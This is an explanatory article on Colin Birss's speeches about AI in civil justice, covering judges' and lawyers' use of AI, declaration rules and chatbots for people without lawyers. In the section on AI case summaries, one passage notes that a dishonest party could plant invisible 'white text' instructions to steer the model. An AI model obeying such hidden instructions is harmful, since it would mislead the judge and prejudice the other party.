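# Colin Birss's speeches on artificial intelligence and the future of civil justice

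## Colin Birss, his offices and his speeches on AI

Sir Colin Birss is an English judge who specialises in intellectual property, the law of patents, copyright and trade marks. Since 1 November 2026 he has been Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales. He has also been the judiciary's lead judge for artificial intelligence since 2023. In speeches since September 2023, he has argued that judges, lawyers and people without lawyers should use AI, as long as a named person takes responsibility for each resulting document. His predecessor, Sir Geoffrey Vos, has spoken about AI more than any other judge, according to the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg in *Judging AI*.

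### Civil justice and the offices he has held

Civil justice is the part of the legal system in which people and companies sue one another, for example over an unpaid bill, an injury, an eviction or a copied design. Criminal justice, where the state prosecutes, is separate, and family courts and tribunals have their own rules. Most civil claims start in the county court. The High Court takes the larger and more specialised ones, and the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal sits above both. Many people in the county court are litigants in person, who conduct their own case without a lawyer, partly because of the cost. Birss (2024) pointed out in *Future Visions of Justice* that the state now funds legal aid for only a few classes of civil claim.

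Birss became a barrister in 1990 and a Queen's Counsel, a senior barrister, in 2008. Much of a junior patent barrister's work is preparing expert evidence, and in *Expert Witnesses*, Birss (2025) recalled helping Robin Jacob QC cross-examine an expert about the Sony Walkman. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls*, he became a specialist circuit judge in 2010, a High Court judge in 2013 and a Court of Appeal judge in 2021. His patent background shows in his speeches, which draw freely on data compression, mobile phone standards and the history of the screw thread.

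In January 2021 he also became Deputy Head of Civil Justice. New Law Journal's *Birss becomes second in command* (2020) explained that the deputy helps the Master of the Rolls lead the county court's judges and sits on the committee that writes the civil courts' rules. He gave up the post on 31 October 2025 and became Chancellor of the High Court the next day. The Chancellor runs the Business and Property Courts day to day. Their work includes commercial disputes, insolvency, intellectual property, trusts and land, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *New Chancellor of the High Court, Lord Justice Birss, sworn in*. On 1 October 2026 a new Business and Property Division replaced the Chancery Division, and Birss was its president for one month before he was promoted.

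The Master of the Rolls is the second most senior judge in England and Wales, after the Lady Chief Justice. The holder presides over the Civil Division of the Court of Appeal, oversees the work of judges in around 140 county courts, and chairs both the rule committee and the Civil Justice Council, the public body that advises on the civil justice system. The lead judge for AI has a narrower role, chairing the steering group that must assess new AI tools before the courts adopt them, as Scottish Legal News reported in October 2026 in *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Rozenberg wrote that spring that Birss had given up the AI role on becoming Chancellor, but this looks like a mistake, since Scottish Legal News still gave him the title in November in *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*.

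None of these offices gives his speeches the force of law. English law comes from Acts of Parliament, rules and regulations made under them, and the reasons judges give when they decide cases. A judge who discusses a point in a lecture may later have to decide it after hearing argument on both sides. Birss is careful about this. When he asked whether a person's exchanges with ChatGPT should be confidential in the way a client's exchanges with a lawyer are, he added that he was "not suggesting either way". Still, a speech by the chair of the rule committee can be a good guide to what the committee will soon discuss. Rose (2026), in *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, quotes him on the need for page limits in the lower courts: "I think there's something to be done there, and I propose to do it."

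### The speeches

Birss spoke about court technology well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The online future of civil justice* (2021), for example, deals with digital files and the remote hearings of the pandemic. He began treating AI as a separate subject in September 2023.

| Date | Audience | Subject | Office at the time | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
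| 14 September 2023 | Law Society, Dispute Resolution Conference | Language models in legal work, including his own use of ChatGPT | Deputy Head of Civil Justice | Press and law-firm reports |
| 30 November 2023 | Competition Law Association, Burrell Lecture | Data standards for the justice system; generative AI in passing | Deputy Head of Civil Justice | Full text |
| 18 March 2024 | King's College London, law school | The future of justice, with AI as one of three themes | Deputy Head of Civil Justice | Full text |
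| 3 December 2024 | Life Sciences Patent Network | AI in the courts and in patent law | Deputy Head of Civil Justice | Full text |
| 20 June 2025 | Expert Witness Institute | Expert witnesses in civil justice | Deputy Head of Civil Justice | Speaking notes |
| 22 April 2026 | City of London Law Society | Judges' use of AI; confidentiality of legal advice from AI | Chancellor of the High Court | Full text |
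| Reported 2 October 2026 | International Conference of Legal Regulators | Trust in AI, lawyers' duties, litigants in person | Chancellor, or president of the new division (the change fell that week) | Press report |
| Announced for 20 November 2026 | University of Glasgow, James Wood Lecture | "AI and Legal Reasoning" | Master of the Rolls | Announcement |

The Law Society talk is the one that made the news, but it is also among the worst recorded. The law firm Ashfords published quotations the same day in *Lord Justice of Appeal uses ChatGPT and put it in his judgment* (2023), and The Independent took nearly identical ones from the Law Society Gazette, so the wording of those lines is fairly secure. The rest of the talk is harder to recover. *How's Justice Birss Finding AI At Work?* (Taddia, 2023) adds that he called on the legal profession to embrace generative AI, meaning AI that produces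 new text or other material, to improve access to justice.

In his Burrell Lecture, *Is a focus on data the way to improve access to justice*, Birss (2023) argued that courts, ombudsmen and advice services should adopt a common data format, so that a person with several connected problems need tell their story only once. He mentioned generative AI in only one sentence, as a way for a specialist website to question a photographer about a copyright claim. Four months later, at King's College, he gave it a much larger role.

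Birss also led the UK delegation to a G7 meeting on justice and AI in 2024, and joined fellow patent judges on a panel about AI and the judiciary that Managing IP's *Tuesday at INTA* covered. In the second half of the December 2024 speech, he turned to patent law, asking when an inventor can patent a method that involves AI and what happens to an invention when no human can credibly claim to have made it.

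### What he means by AI

Birss (2024), in *The Impact and Value of AI for IP and the Courts*, defines AI as machine learning systems that take in very large quantities of data, build mathematical models of its characteristics, and use them to make probabilistic predictions. These systems learn patterns from examples, whereas ordinary programs follow rules that people wrote. His first example is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2020 and which predicts how a protein folds.

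His second example is the large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Developers train such a model on an enormous body of text by repeatedly having it predict the next word or part of a word and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. When somebody types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This process doesn't check whether a sentence is true, which is why a model can produce a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, such as a citation to a case that never existed.

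Birss says that these systems create a "facsimile" of understanding, and do so "merely by predicting the next likely word in a sequence". The word "merely" slightly undersells them, because developers now also train models by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Next-word prediction therefore describes how a model produces text better than it describes everything the model has learned. But his argument depends little on this. At King's College he said that such systems do not really understand at all, and that for many practical purposes one might as well treat them as if they did. He takes a lawyer's approach, putting the philosophical question aside and asking whether the output is good enough for the job.

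By April 2026 he had become more careful about the words he used for AI. In *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he named two ways these systems differ from the computers lawyers were used to. They appear to "operate on the basis that they understand English", a phrase he chose to avoid a debate about treating machines as people. They are also probabilistic, by which he now meant that the same question will not get the same answer every time.

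That is a different sense of the word from the one in his 2024 definition. A model could calculate probabilities and still always choose the likeliest word, in which case its answers would barely vary. Chatbots' answers vary because their makers usually have the software choose words with some randomness. The second sense is a bigger problem for courts, because a tool that gave a good summary on Monday may give a slightly different one on Tuesday. The term AI had also narrowed by then. It included protein folding in 2024, but in 2026 Birss told the City lawyers that people now mean large language models when they talk about AI.

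He arrived at the 2024 definition by rejecting a simpler one he had heard at the G7 meeting, that AI means machines that can do tasks done by people. He objects that what counts as AI would then depend on when one asks. At Harvard in the early twentieth century, Annie Jump Cannon and her colleagues did what is now called astrophysics, and Cannon's classification of stars by their spectra is still in use. People called the group the Harvard "computers" and described their job as working as "calculators". Because people did calculation then, a pocket calculator would have counted as AI in 1900 under the simpler definition. Hardly anyone would call the same device AI now. Birss remembers the change reaching his own school, where in 1980 he sat one exam that allowed calculators and another that banned them.

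The objection succeeds against the definition as stated. The definition could be changed to "tasks that people thought only people could do", which Birss suspects is what its users mean, but he finds that version no more helpful. It identifies what surprised people but gives very little information about the machine. His own definition is based on how the system works, which makes it steadier, but it excludes ordinary software that has taken over a task from court staff, such as the fixed formula that the online money claims service uses to set a debtor's weekly repayments. For somebody subject to a court order, what the machine has the power to do may matter more than whether it learned from examples.

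Birss had already told the Harvard story at King's College to make a different point. There he asked whether "lawyer" and "judge" might, like "computer", come to mean machines. He thought not, because Cannon could also be called a "scientist", and scientists are still people, with far better tools. The history would support the opposite answer just as well, since the job of human computer did disappear. His conclusion depends on a separate claim in the same speech, that public trust in the legal system requires people at its heart. He also warned against relying on the idea that machines will never manage particular tasks, because such predictions usually turn out to be wrong.

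### From "a force for good" to "cautious but positive"

Birss told the King's College audience in March 2024 that AI "can and should be a force for good", and that he expected it to be one "as long as it is done properly and appropriately". He closed the December speech with the same condition, saying there is "every prospect" that society will benefit if we get it right. In April 2026 he recommended "cautious optimism", saying there were good reasons for both care and hope. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October 2026, promises an approach that is "cautious but positive".

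There is little evidence that Birss became less enthusiastic about AI, although the phrases suggest it when read in sequence. The condition was there from the start, and the phrases answer different questions. "A force for good" is a forecast about what the technology will do, "cautious optimism" is advice to lawyers on what attitude to take, and "cautious but positive" describes how an institution means to buy and test software. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, attributes the last phrase to Birss himself, reasonably, since he issued the statement. But the statement's wording is "our approach", and an institution's policy will normally sound more careful than an after-dinner speech. The warmer language also continued. Birss told the patent lawyers in December 2024 that AI has "potentially transformative implications" for justice, and the same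 three words appear in the Position Statement, in the first paragraph on its purpose.

In his talk to the legal regulators, reported a week before that statement, Birss addressed the common argument that people should not use AI because they cannot trust it. "I agree with the premise, but not with the conclusion," Rose quotes him as saying. On this view, people can use AI as long as they keep distrusting it. He had reasoned in much the same way in September 2023, when he defended putting a ChatGPT summary into a judgment by saying that he already knew the answer and could recognise a good one.

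Birss's caution has become more detailed. In 2024 he was mostly imagining uses for AI, and admitted that he did not know for sure how well a language model would summarise a case for a judge. By 2026 he could describe secure tools in use and trials under way, as well as the new problem of how much AI-drafted material litigants in person were sending to the courts. The Position Statement adds that judges may use only approved tools, a restriction that would have ruled out his own experiment with public ChatGPT three years earlier.

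The difference may be one of substance on the question of whether AI should decide cases. In December 2024 Birss could imagine AI deciding small money claims, with an appeal to a human judge, whereas the judiciary's policy is now that AI will "support but not replace" judicial decisions. The two are compatible, because he was speculating about a capability he thought AI did not yet have, and the policy governs what judges do today. In the autumn of 2026 he told the regulators that any move to machine decisions would need "some proper legislative basis", which leaves the possibility open and the choice to Parliament.

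## How judges, lawyers and experts may use AI, and who answers for it

Whenever Birss recommends a professional use of AI, he adds the condition that whoever issues a document is responsible for all of it, whatever tool helped to write it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) applies the same rule to judges, who are "personally responsible for material which is produced in their name". In his April 2026 speech, which the Judiciary published, Birss summarised the guidance in three points: judges may use AI if they wish, they take full responsibility for what goes out in their name, and they should use only systems they are sure are secure. Security matters because a public chatbot may learn from what people type into it, and because entering court data could break data protection law.

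Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, and the AI Guidance makes no exception for AI. The losing party may therefore never learn that the judge used it. Catching AI errors then depends mostly on the judge's own checking, which is easier for some tasks than for others.

### A paragraph of law from ChatGPT

In 2023, Birss told the Law Society that he had put a ChatGPT summary of an area of law, a single paragraph, in a judgment. In the quotations that Ashfords published, he explained that he had been about to write such a paragraph himself. Some reports wrongly said he had asked about an area he did not know, which reverses the point of the story.

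Whether this use is consistent with the AI Guidance depends on that difference. The guidance lists legal research as "not recommended" because AI is a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify. The same entry allows judges to use AI as a reminder of material they would recognise as correct, as long as they check the final text against an authoritative legal source. Birss used it as a reminder. The check is still worth making, because an expert will usually spot a wrong rule but may not notice if the AI omits an exception, or a recent case that he has also forgotten. The quotations do not identify the judgment or the area of law, so outsiders cannot judge how good the paragraph was.

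### A summary for every judge

At King's College in March 2024, Birss went further and proposed that every judge who receives a new case should get a cover sheet with a brief summary of it. A language model would produce the summary from the case papers, and the judge would read it before the hearing. People already prepare such summaries for some judges. Lawyers in the Administrative Court, which reviews the decisions of public bodies, write summaries that Birss called invaluable, and cases reach the Court of Appeal with a similar sheet.

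Birss described a good summary as "lossy compression", a term from information theory for shortening a message by permanently discarding some of its information. Pedants write poor summaries, he said, because they cannot bear to lose the detail. A message can also be shortened without losing any information, but only up to a limit that depends on how predictable the message is. A record of 1,000 tosses of a fair coin needs 1,000 bits. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, about 470 bits are enough on average, because a short code can stand for a long run of heads. Digital phone calls use lossy compression, which removes much of the higher-frequency sound. Birss recalled stories from the 1990s of dogs that did not recognise their owners' voices over a mobile phone.

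The comparison is limited because engineers decide in advance which frequencies to drop, whereas what a language model leaves out varies with each set of papers, so the judge cannot know what sort of thing is missing. The model can also add something that was never in the papers. A dishonest party might try to steer it with "white text", instructions written in white on a white background so that they are invisible to people but readable by software. The AI Guidance warns about this.

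Birss accepts that the summaries will contain mistakes. He argues that the mistakes stop mattering because a summary only speeds up the judge's preparation and is no longer relevant once the judge has listened to the parties.

The obvious objection is anchoring, the tendency of the first information a person receives to influence later judgments. A judge who reads a summary that begins with a tenant's unpaid rent may hear later evidence about a broken boiler as an excuse, but might have seen the unpaid rent as a response to the boiler if the summary had begun there. Both summaries could be accurate. At a hearing, one side will usually object to a false statement, but the parties are less able to correct emphasis when neither knows what the judge has read. Birss offered no evidence that this influence wears off.

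He did reply to the worry about accuracy, saying that people who write summaries also make mistakes and their summaries are still useful. That is fair, and it also shows that the courts already accept some risk of anchoring. But a judge can ask a lawyer why a point is missing and get a real reason. And if every court used the same model, any tendency to emphasise certain points would affect thousands of cases, whereas individual lawyers differ in what they emphasise.

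Birss suggested, almost in passing, that the parties could see the summary as well. This is a better answer to anchoring, because they could then dispute the summary's slant at the start. It would not help with what Birss called "electronic box work", the applications that judges decide on the papers without a hearing. For those, the safeguard is the AI Guidance's requirement that judges always read the underlying documents. That requirement also limits how much time a summary saves, since it can help a judge to read faster but cannot replace the reading. In April 2026 the courts service, HMCTS (2026), listed case summaries among the uses it was exploring.

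### Checking and anonymising a finished judgment

Birss now uses AI regularly on his own judgments. Once he has finished writing one, he asks a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot, which all judges in England and Wales can use, to list any internal inconsistencies. He then decides what to change. "It makes me produce better judgments," he said in May 2026, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026). He acknowledged that a clerk or judicial assistant could do a similar job, but the software takes seconds. That autumn, he told the legal regulators that the software was good at this and "can be quite annoying", as Rose reported.

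This is probably the safest use of the five. After a false alarm, the judge has to reread a little, and a missed contradiction leaves the judgment no worse than before, unless the judge has begun to proofread less carefully. The check only compares the judgment with itself, so it will miss evidence that is misstated in the same way throughout. The case for it rests on one judge's experience, though other judges can easily try it themselves.

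Anonymisation also starts from a finished judgment, which the judge has written in the normal way. The software suggests what to remove, and the judge accepts or rejects each suggestion. This matters most in family cases, where courts want to publish their reasoning without exposing a child. Some judges have found that the software picks up the risk of "jigsaw" identification, where details that are harmless separately identify somebody in combination. For example, a judgment might omit a girl's name, but her neighbours would still recognise her immediately if it mentioned her village, her rare illness and her father's job as a helicopter pilot.

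Failures are harder to catch here. The judge sees every suggestion the software makes, but a combination that both have missed looks like ordinary text, and nobody can fully undo publication. The software works well as a check on the judge's own reading, but relying on it alone would be dangerous.

### Sorting a million documents

Technology-assisted review is much older than ChatGPT. Lawyers use it in large cases for disclosure, the stage when each side has to go through its own records and hand over the relevant ones. Experienced lawyers label a small set of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a machine learning model learns from those labels and then sorts the whole collection, which may run to a terabyte. The English courts approved the method in 2016, in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB*. Birss has heard people call it less efficient than human review. He replies that the human reviewer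 is probably a paralegal, who might not do the job better. He also suggested, as a possibility worth investigating, that a machine may be less prone to look only for what supports its side's theory.

Lawyers can check a sample of the model's decisions, since checking all of them would defeat the purpose of using it. If the model rejects a million documents and a random sample of 1,000 of them includes two relevant ones, the rejected pile probably holds about 2,000 relevant documents, with a wide margin either way. The parties can then argue about whether that is good enough. Newer tools work from written instructions, and the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) raises the question of whether a party should have to disclose these prompts and how it tested them. The council knew of no dispute about this that had needed a court to intervene.

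### Using AI without trusting it

Birss argues that people can use AI while distrusting it, but warns that they must keep the distrust in mind. He told the regulators that it is safe to use AI to summarise text one already knows, and that most of what most lawyers do is summarising.

The argument works when the user can tell a good answer from a bad one with less effort than doing the job unaided. This is true of Birss's ChatGPT paragraph and his consistency checks. It is also true of more legal research than the AI Guidance might suggest, because a lawyer can look up an unfamiliar case in a law report and read it. But looking up citations will not reveal an important case that the software left out. Omissions are also hard to detect in anonymisation and, without sampling, in document review. Distrusting an answer is also of little use to someone who cannot check it, which is the position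 of many people without lawyers.

The better a tool gets, the harder it is to remember not to trust it. A judge who has read fifty accurate summaries will find it hard to be suspicious of the next one. The personal responsibility rule gives the judge a strong reason to keep checking, but it does not make checking easier.

The rule is less clear about what happens to a judge who fails to check. Birss said in May that it would be "obviously ridiculous" for a judge to blame AI for citing a case that did not exist. Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, cites a newspaper report that a Quebec judge had used AI to write a judgment containing invented cases. Quebec's courts responded with guidelines that allow judges to use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse facts or draft reasons. Birss's consistency checks would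 probably be allowed under those guidelines. His case summaries might not be, since it is hard to summarise a dispute without characterising the facts. The English AI Guidance leaves more to the individual judge and sets no penalty for getting it wrong.

The Position Statement adds controls that do not depend on individual judges. It limits judges to approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, meet business standards of data protection and have web access switched off. A model without web access cannot look up recent cases, which is another reason not to use it for research. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. Scottish Legal News reported that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion.

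The judiciary has run pilots on summaries, transcription, redaction, plain-language writing, chronologies, document analysis and administrative work, starting with lower-risk uses. According to the passages Rose quotes, the pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed, and the lessons shaped the statement. Those passages give no error rates or checking times. Readers would most want these figures, because a summary saves no time if checking it takes as long as writing one.

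### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers answer for what they file, much as judges answer for their judgments, but the penalties for lawyers are explicit. In *Ayinde* (2025), the Divisional Court condemned court documents that cited non-existent cases and stressed that AI was no excuse, according to New Law Journal's *AI hallucinations land lawyers in hot water*. A court can publicly rebuke a lawyer, order them to pay costs, strike out the case, refer the lawyer to a regulator or the police, or begin contempt proceedings.

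After *Ayinde*, New Law Journal reported that Birss had suggested lawyers might in future have to certify either that a document was free of AI or that they had verified its use. In February 2026, however, the Civil Justice Council's working group on the subject, which he chaired, proposed that lawyers should not have to declare AI use in statements of case (which set out a claim or defence) or skeleton arguments (which outline the legal argument), provided the document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it.

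The Civil Justice Council gave practical reasons against requiring lawyers to declare their use of AI. AI is becoming part of so many legal tools that it may soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used it, and declarations would lead to further questions and delay. Requiring lawyers to name the tool might also suggest that it shared the responsibility. Other courts disagree, including the Northern District of Texas, which requires lawyers to disclose on the first page of a brief that they prepared it with generative AI.

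The council's position seems right for documents that contain argument, because the court can test an argument by reading the cases, whoever or whatever drafted it. A declaration could prompt a judge to look up the citations, but a judge can do that without one, and a lawyer careless enough to file invented cases might well sign an inaccurate declaration.

### Witnesses and experts

Evidence is different because its value depends on where it came from. A witness who takes full responsibility for an AI-written account of a car crash has still not given the court her own memory of it. The court rules already require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. The working group's final report, published in October 2026, therefore recommended that witnesses of fact, who testify about what happened, declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of their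 statements, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

| Document | Proposal, February 2026 | Recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of case and skeleton arguments | No AI declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | The same |
| Disclosure lists | No AI declaration | Possible guidance, depending on a separate review of disclosure |
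| Statements by witnesses of fact | For trial, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert reports | The expert explains any use beyond administrative tasks and names the tool | The expert declares any AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |

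Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) reports that the consultation produced broad agreement about lawyers' documents but "different views" about witness statements. Some respondents feared that AI could reshape or embellish a person's evidence without anyone noticing. Lawyers have always helped witnesses write their statements, and the working group observed that many of these concerns were not new. It asked whether cross-examination and the existing statement of truth might be enough.

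Alongside the consultation, Legal Futures reported a criminal appeal about a witness in a rape trial who had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The trial judge halted the case, but the Court of Appeal ordered a new trial, saying that the jury could see the AI material and take it into account. This supports the view that ordinary trial methods can cope with AI-influenced evidence. But they could do so in that case because the material had come to light, which favours some form of declaration.

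The wording will be difficult because "influenced" is a broad word. A lawyer quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons called for precision, given how many different things people do with AI. If a witness asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph and it changes "I think he was speeding" to "he was speeding", it has clearly influenced the evidence, but lawyers could disagree about whether it has done so if it only reorders the sentences.

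Experts would have more freedom, because a court wants their reasoning as well as their observations. In his June 2025 speech to the Expert Witness Institute, Birss said that a court given only an expert's conclusion may as well delegate the decision to the expert. The court needs to see the material behind the opinion, a principle he traced to a 1782 case about the silting up of a Norfolk harbour. He said an expert who uses AI merely to find potentially relevant documents in the other side's disclosure need not mention it, just as they need not mention a word search. But if the expert claims that these are the only important documents in the collection, they must explain the AI search, because the claim depends on it.

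That distinction is sensible, but the recommended wording may blur it. A search tool that selects which documents an expert reads could easily influence the substance of the report. Experts need clear advice. In a 2025 survey of 525 expert witnesses cited by the Civil Justice Council, 20% had used AI in the role. Kennedys' *AI*, a law firm's commentary, reports that 89% of respondents thought experts needed specific guidance and 14% would accept an instruction even if the solicitor insisted on supplying an AI-generated draft of their report.

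None of these recommendations is yet a rule. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* lists 15, and the main one is that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee should write a practice direction, a set of detailed instructions that supplements the court rules. Birss now chairs that committee, so he will oversee the drafting of rules that his own working group proposed. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that by 9 November one judge had already told expert witnesses to be open about their use of AI.

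## AI help for people without lawyers

Birss told his King's College audience that AI would "democratise legal help" for people such as tenants who have just received an eviction notice. However, these tenants usually cannot tell whether a chatbot's advice is right.

Many everyday legal problems involve too little money to justify a lawyer's fee, and Birss thinks it is unrealistic to expect professionals ever to give individual advice on all of them. So people search the web instead. He argues that a search engine works well for people who would recognise the right answer, but badly for those who have never known it, because they have to choose which results to trust. A chatbot gives them an answer directly, so it is worth having if it helps them more than a search engine would, even if a lawyer would be much better. He put the same comparison to the legal regulators in autumn 2026. Rose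 quotes him as saying that many people who use chatbots "would never see a real lawyer".

The best British evidence on that premise is JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (about one in six) had used a chatbot for help with it. About 34% of those users had also sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 45% of non-users, so most people in both groups had managed without a solicitor, as Birss supposes.

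Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users used 3.7 sources of help on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. One person pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Many users therefore use the chatbot alongside other help, which may correct a wrong answer. The survey cannot show whether chatbots are drawing people away from solicitors or whether people who could not afford a solicitor turn to chatbots.

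### The Stanford test

Birss's main evidence that chatbots beat search engines comes from Margaret Hagan, who directs the Legal Design Lab at Stanford. He heard her speak in November 2023 at the Civil Justice Council's *12th National Forum*. As he described the test, her team gave a small group of ordinary people the kind of legal problem they would be very unlikely to get professional advice about. They got accurate advice about 40% of the time when they used Google, and 60 or 65% of the time when they had to use ChatGPT.

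On these figures, 40 out of 100 people with the same problem would get accurate advice if they used Google, and 60 to 65 would if they used ChatGPT. ChatGPT would help 20 to 25 more people but would still mislead 35 to 40.

Whether ChatGPT also does less harm than Google depends on what people do with bad advice. Somebody who has read six contradictory websites may realise she is confused and ring an advice line, whereas somebody with one fluent answer may act on it. Google leaves 60 people badly advised, so if ChatGPT's users were more than about 1.7 times as likely as Google's to act on a bad answer, the more accurate tool would lead more people into mistakes. Nobody seems to have measured that ratio. Bad advice can also be harmless. In an example from the Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How do we measure mistakes and harms of legal services?*, a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has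 60 days to pay her arrears, she sends the answer to her landlord, and he gives her the 60 days.

Birss said he did not want to "over-interpret" the results, and concluded only that language models were worth investigating. He was right to be careful, because his account does not make clear whether the same people used Google first and ChatGPT second. If they did, they already knew something about the problem when they reached ChatGPT, which would make it look more helpful than it was. His speech may also be the only public record of the percentages. Hagan gave none when she discussed her research in an interview with Poggio (2024), *Stanford Prof On Using Legal AI To Help Real People*.

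Her lab published a study from the same autumn, but it measured users' trust in chatbots and had no comparison group using Google search. The Stanford Legal Design Lab (2024) reported on 43 interviews, about half of them at a family courthouse, in which people tried ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing Chat on a fictional eviction. Participants' average trust in the tool rose from 2.3 to 3.4 out of 6 after they used it. Some who said they did not trust it still took details for granted, such as the number of days a local law allowed. The chatbots also gave incomplete lists of rights and options, with no warning that anything was missing.

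Today's models are much better than the ones Hagan tested. Vals AI (2025) found that both specialist legal products and general ones, including ChatGPT, could give highly accurate answers to legal research questions. But those were the kind of questions lawyers ask. One of the Stanford beginners typed only "renters rights", and a question that vague can produce an answer that is true but doesn't apply to the person's situation.

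Users also cannot rely on how an answer sounds. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) scored models' answers separately for relevance and correctness. Every model stayed on topic, but the correlation between the two scores across individual answers was only 0.08, so a more relevant answer was hardly more likely to be correct.

The comparison with Google has also become less clear. Advicenow's *How successful are people at using the internet to find solutions* describes an older University College London study in which 100 undergraduates gave significantly more correct answers to legal questions after searching the web. Google now puts AI-written answers above many of its results. In December 2024 Birss said again that ChatGPT, though inaccurate in many important ways, was a better legal adviser than a Google search for somebody who knows no law. He is probably right, but he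 cited no new test.

### A checked database and a law firm for small debts

Birss wants people without lawyers to have alternatives to a general chatbot. One that he favours uses a language model to interpret the question but takes its answers only from a database that people have already checked. The courts service tried a simple version to help its own staff use an IT system. Birss called the test successful, and it also exposed inconsistencies in help material that the service had thought was consistent.

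The software is safer if it displays the approved text word for word, because it then cannot invent a rule, although it can still pick the wrong entry. If it writes a new answer based on the entry, it can also misstate the entry. Commercial legal research tools mostly write new answers, and Magesh, Surani and colleagues found in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that leading ones hallucinated. The Bar Council's *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the rate as 17% to 33% of queries. Newer versions probably do better, but linking a system to a good database does not by itself make it accurate.

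The government is developing a similar assistant for separated parents who disagree about where a child should live or whom the child should see. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Chatbots*, it draws on content from the government's website and suggests ways to settle the dispute outside court. This is a sensible place to start because the official guidance already exists but is long and confusing. But a checked database is less help to someone whose problem its writers didn't anticipate.

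Birss's other example is Garfield, which he described in December 2024, a couple of weeks after it appeared online, as in effect an AI law firm. It recovers debts through the county court. A plumber with an unpaid invoice, for example, would go through these steps:

1. The plumber explains the debt in ordinary language, in speech or writing.
2. Garfield helps him follow the pre-action protocol, the steps that the court expects before anyone sues, such as giving the debtor a proper chance to pay.
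3. If he decides to sue, it prepares the claim form and drafts the Particulars of Claim, which set out what the customer owes and why.
4. It files both documents automatically, through an electronic link to the court's system.
5. If the customer replies by email, it manages the correspondence and advises the plumber on what the reply means for his claim.
6. If the customer does not defend the claim, it obtains default judgment, a court order to pay that requires no trial.

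Debt claims suit this approach because they are similar and often depend on a few documents. Garfield has insurance and a solicitor in overall charge, whereas someone who drafts a claim with ChatGPT is solely responsible for it. When Birss spoke, the company was still discussing regulation with the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which authorised it as a law firm in 2025.

Most consumer tools are closer to ChatGPT in this respect. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* reports that almost no standards exist specifically for consumer legal AI. The board, which oversees the legal profession's regulators, found protection especially weak in identifying vulnerable users and giving people a way to complain.

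Birss offered Garfield as an example of AI's "democratising effect", and for the plumber it is one. But the plumber's customer may not have a lawyer either. If claims become cheap to bring but defending them does not become equally easy, more people will lose by default, including some who had a good reason not to pay. A tool that helped debtors respond would offset this, and the checked-database design would suit it.

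### Telling the story once

Better advice does not help much if each problem leads to a different institution with its own forms. Birss gives the example of a man who loses his job because of an injury, so he cannot pay the rent and his family breaks up. He might need an employment tribunal, the county court and the family court. Under the shared data standard that Birss first proposed in his Burrell Lecture, the man could explain everything to the Housing Ombudsman when his landlord threatened eviction. With his consent, the ombudsman could send the relevant facts to Acas, the conciliation service that people must contact before most employment claims. If conciliation failed, the same data could be used to start a court case.

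Birss takes the idea from mobile phones, which work together because rival manufacturers follow common standards. The state would specify the format without building one enormous computer system. He said that the Online Procedure Rule Committee, which makes rules for digital proceedings, could set the standard under section 24 of the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, which he misdated to 2023. Lord Briggs pointed out in *AI and Civil Justice* (2026) that by May 2026 the committee had consulted on draft rules but had still not issued final ones.

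### More claims and longer documents

Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court judge, had recommended such a committee ten years earlier, and he used the delay as a warning about AI. When the courts began to go digital, nobody first settled in public what the new rules should achieve. Officials and judges wrote temporary rules as each system arrived. Birss has said that one set, for electronic filing, was "drafted in a hurry", and it stayed in force for almost ten years. Briggs did not blame the drafters, whom Birss had led. Briggs wants the objectives and principles for AI worked out before it fully arrives, even though nobody can yet write the detailed rules. One question he raises is whether litigants in person should have to disclose that AI drafted their documents.

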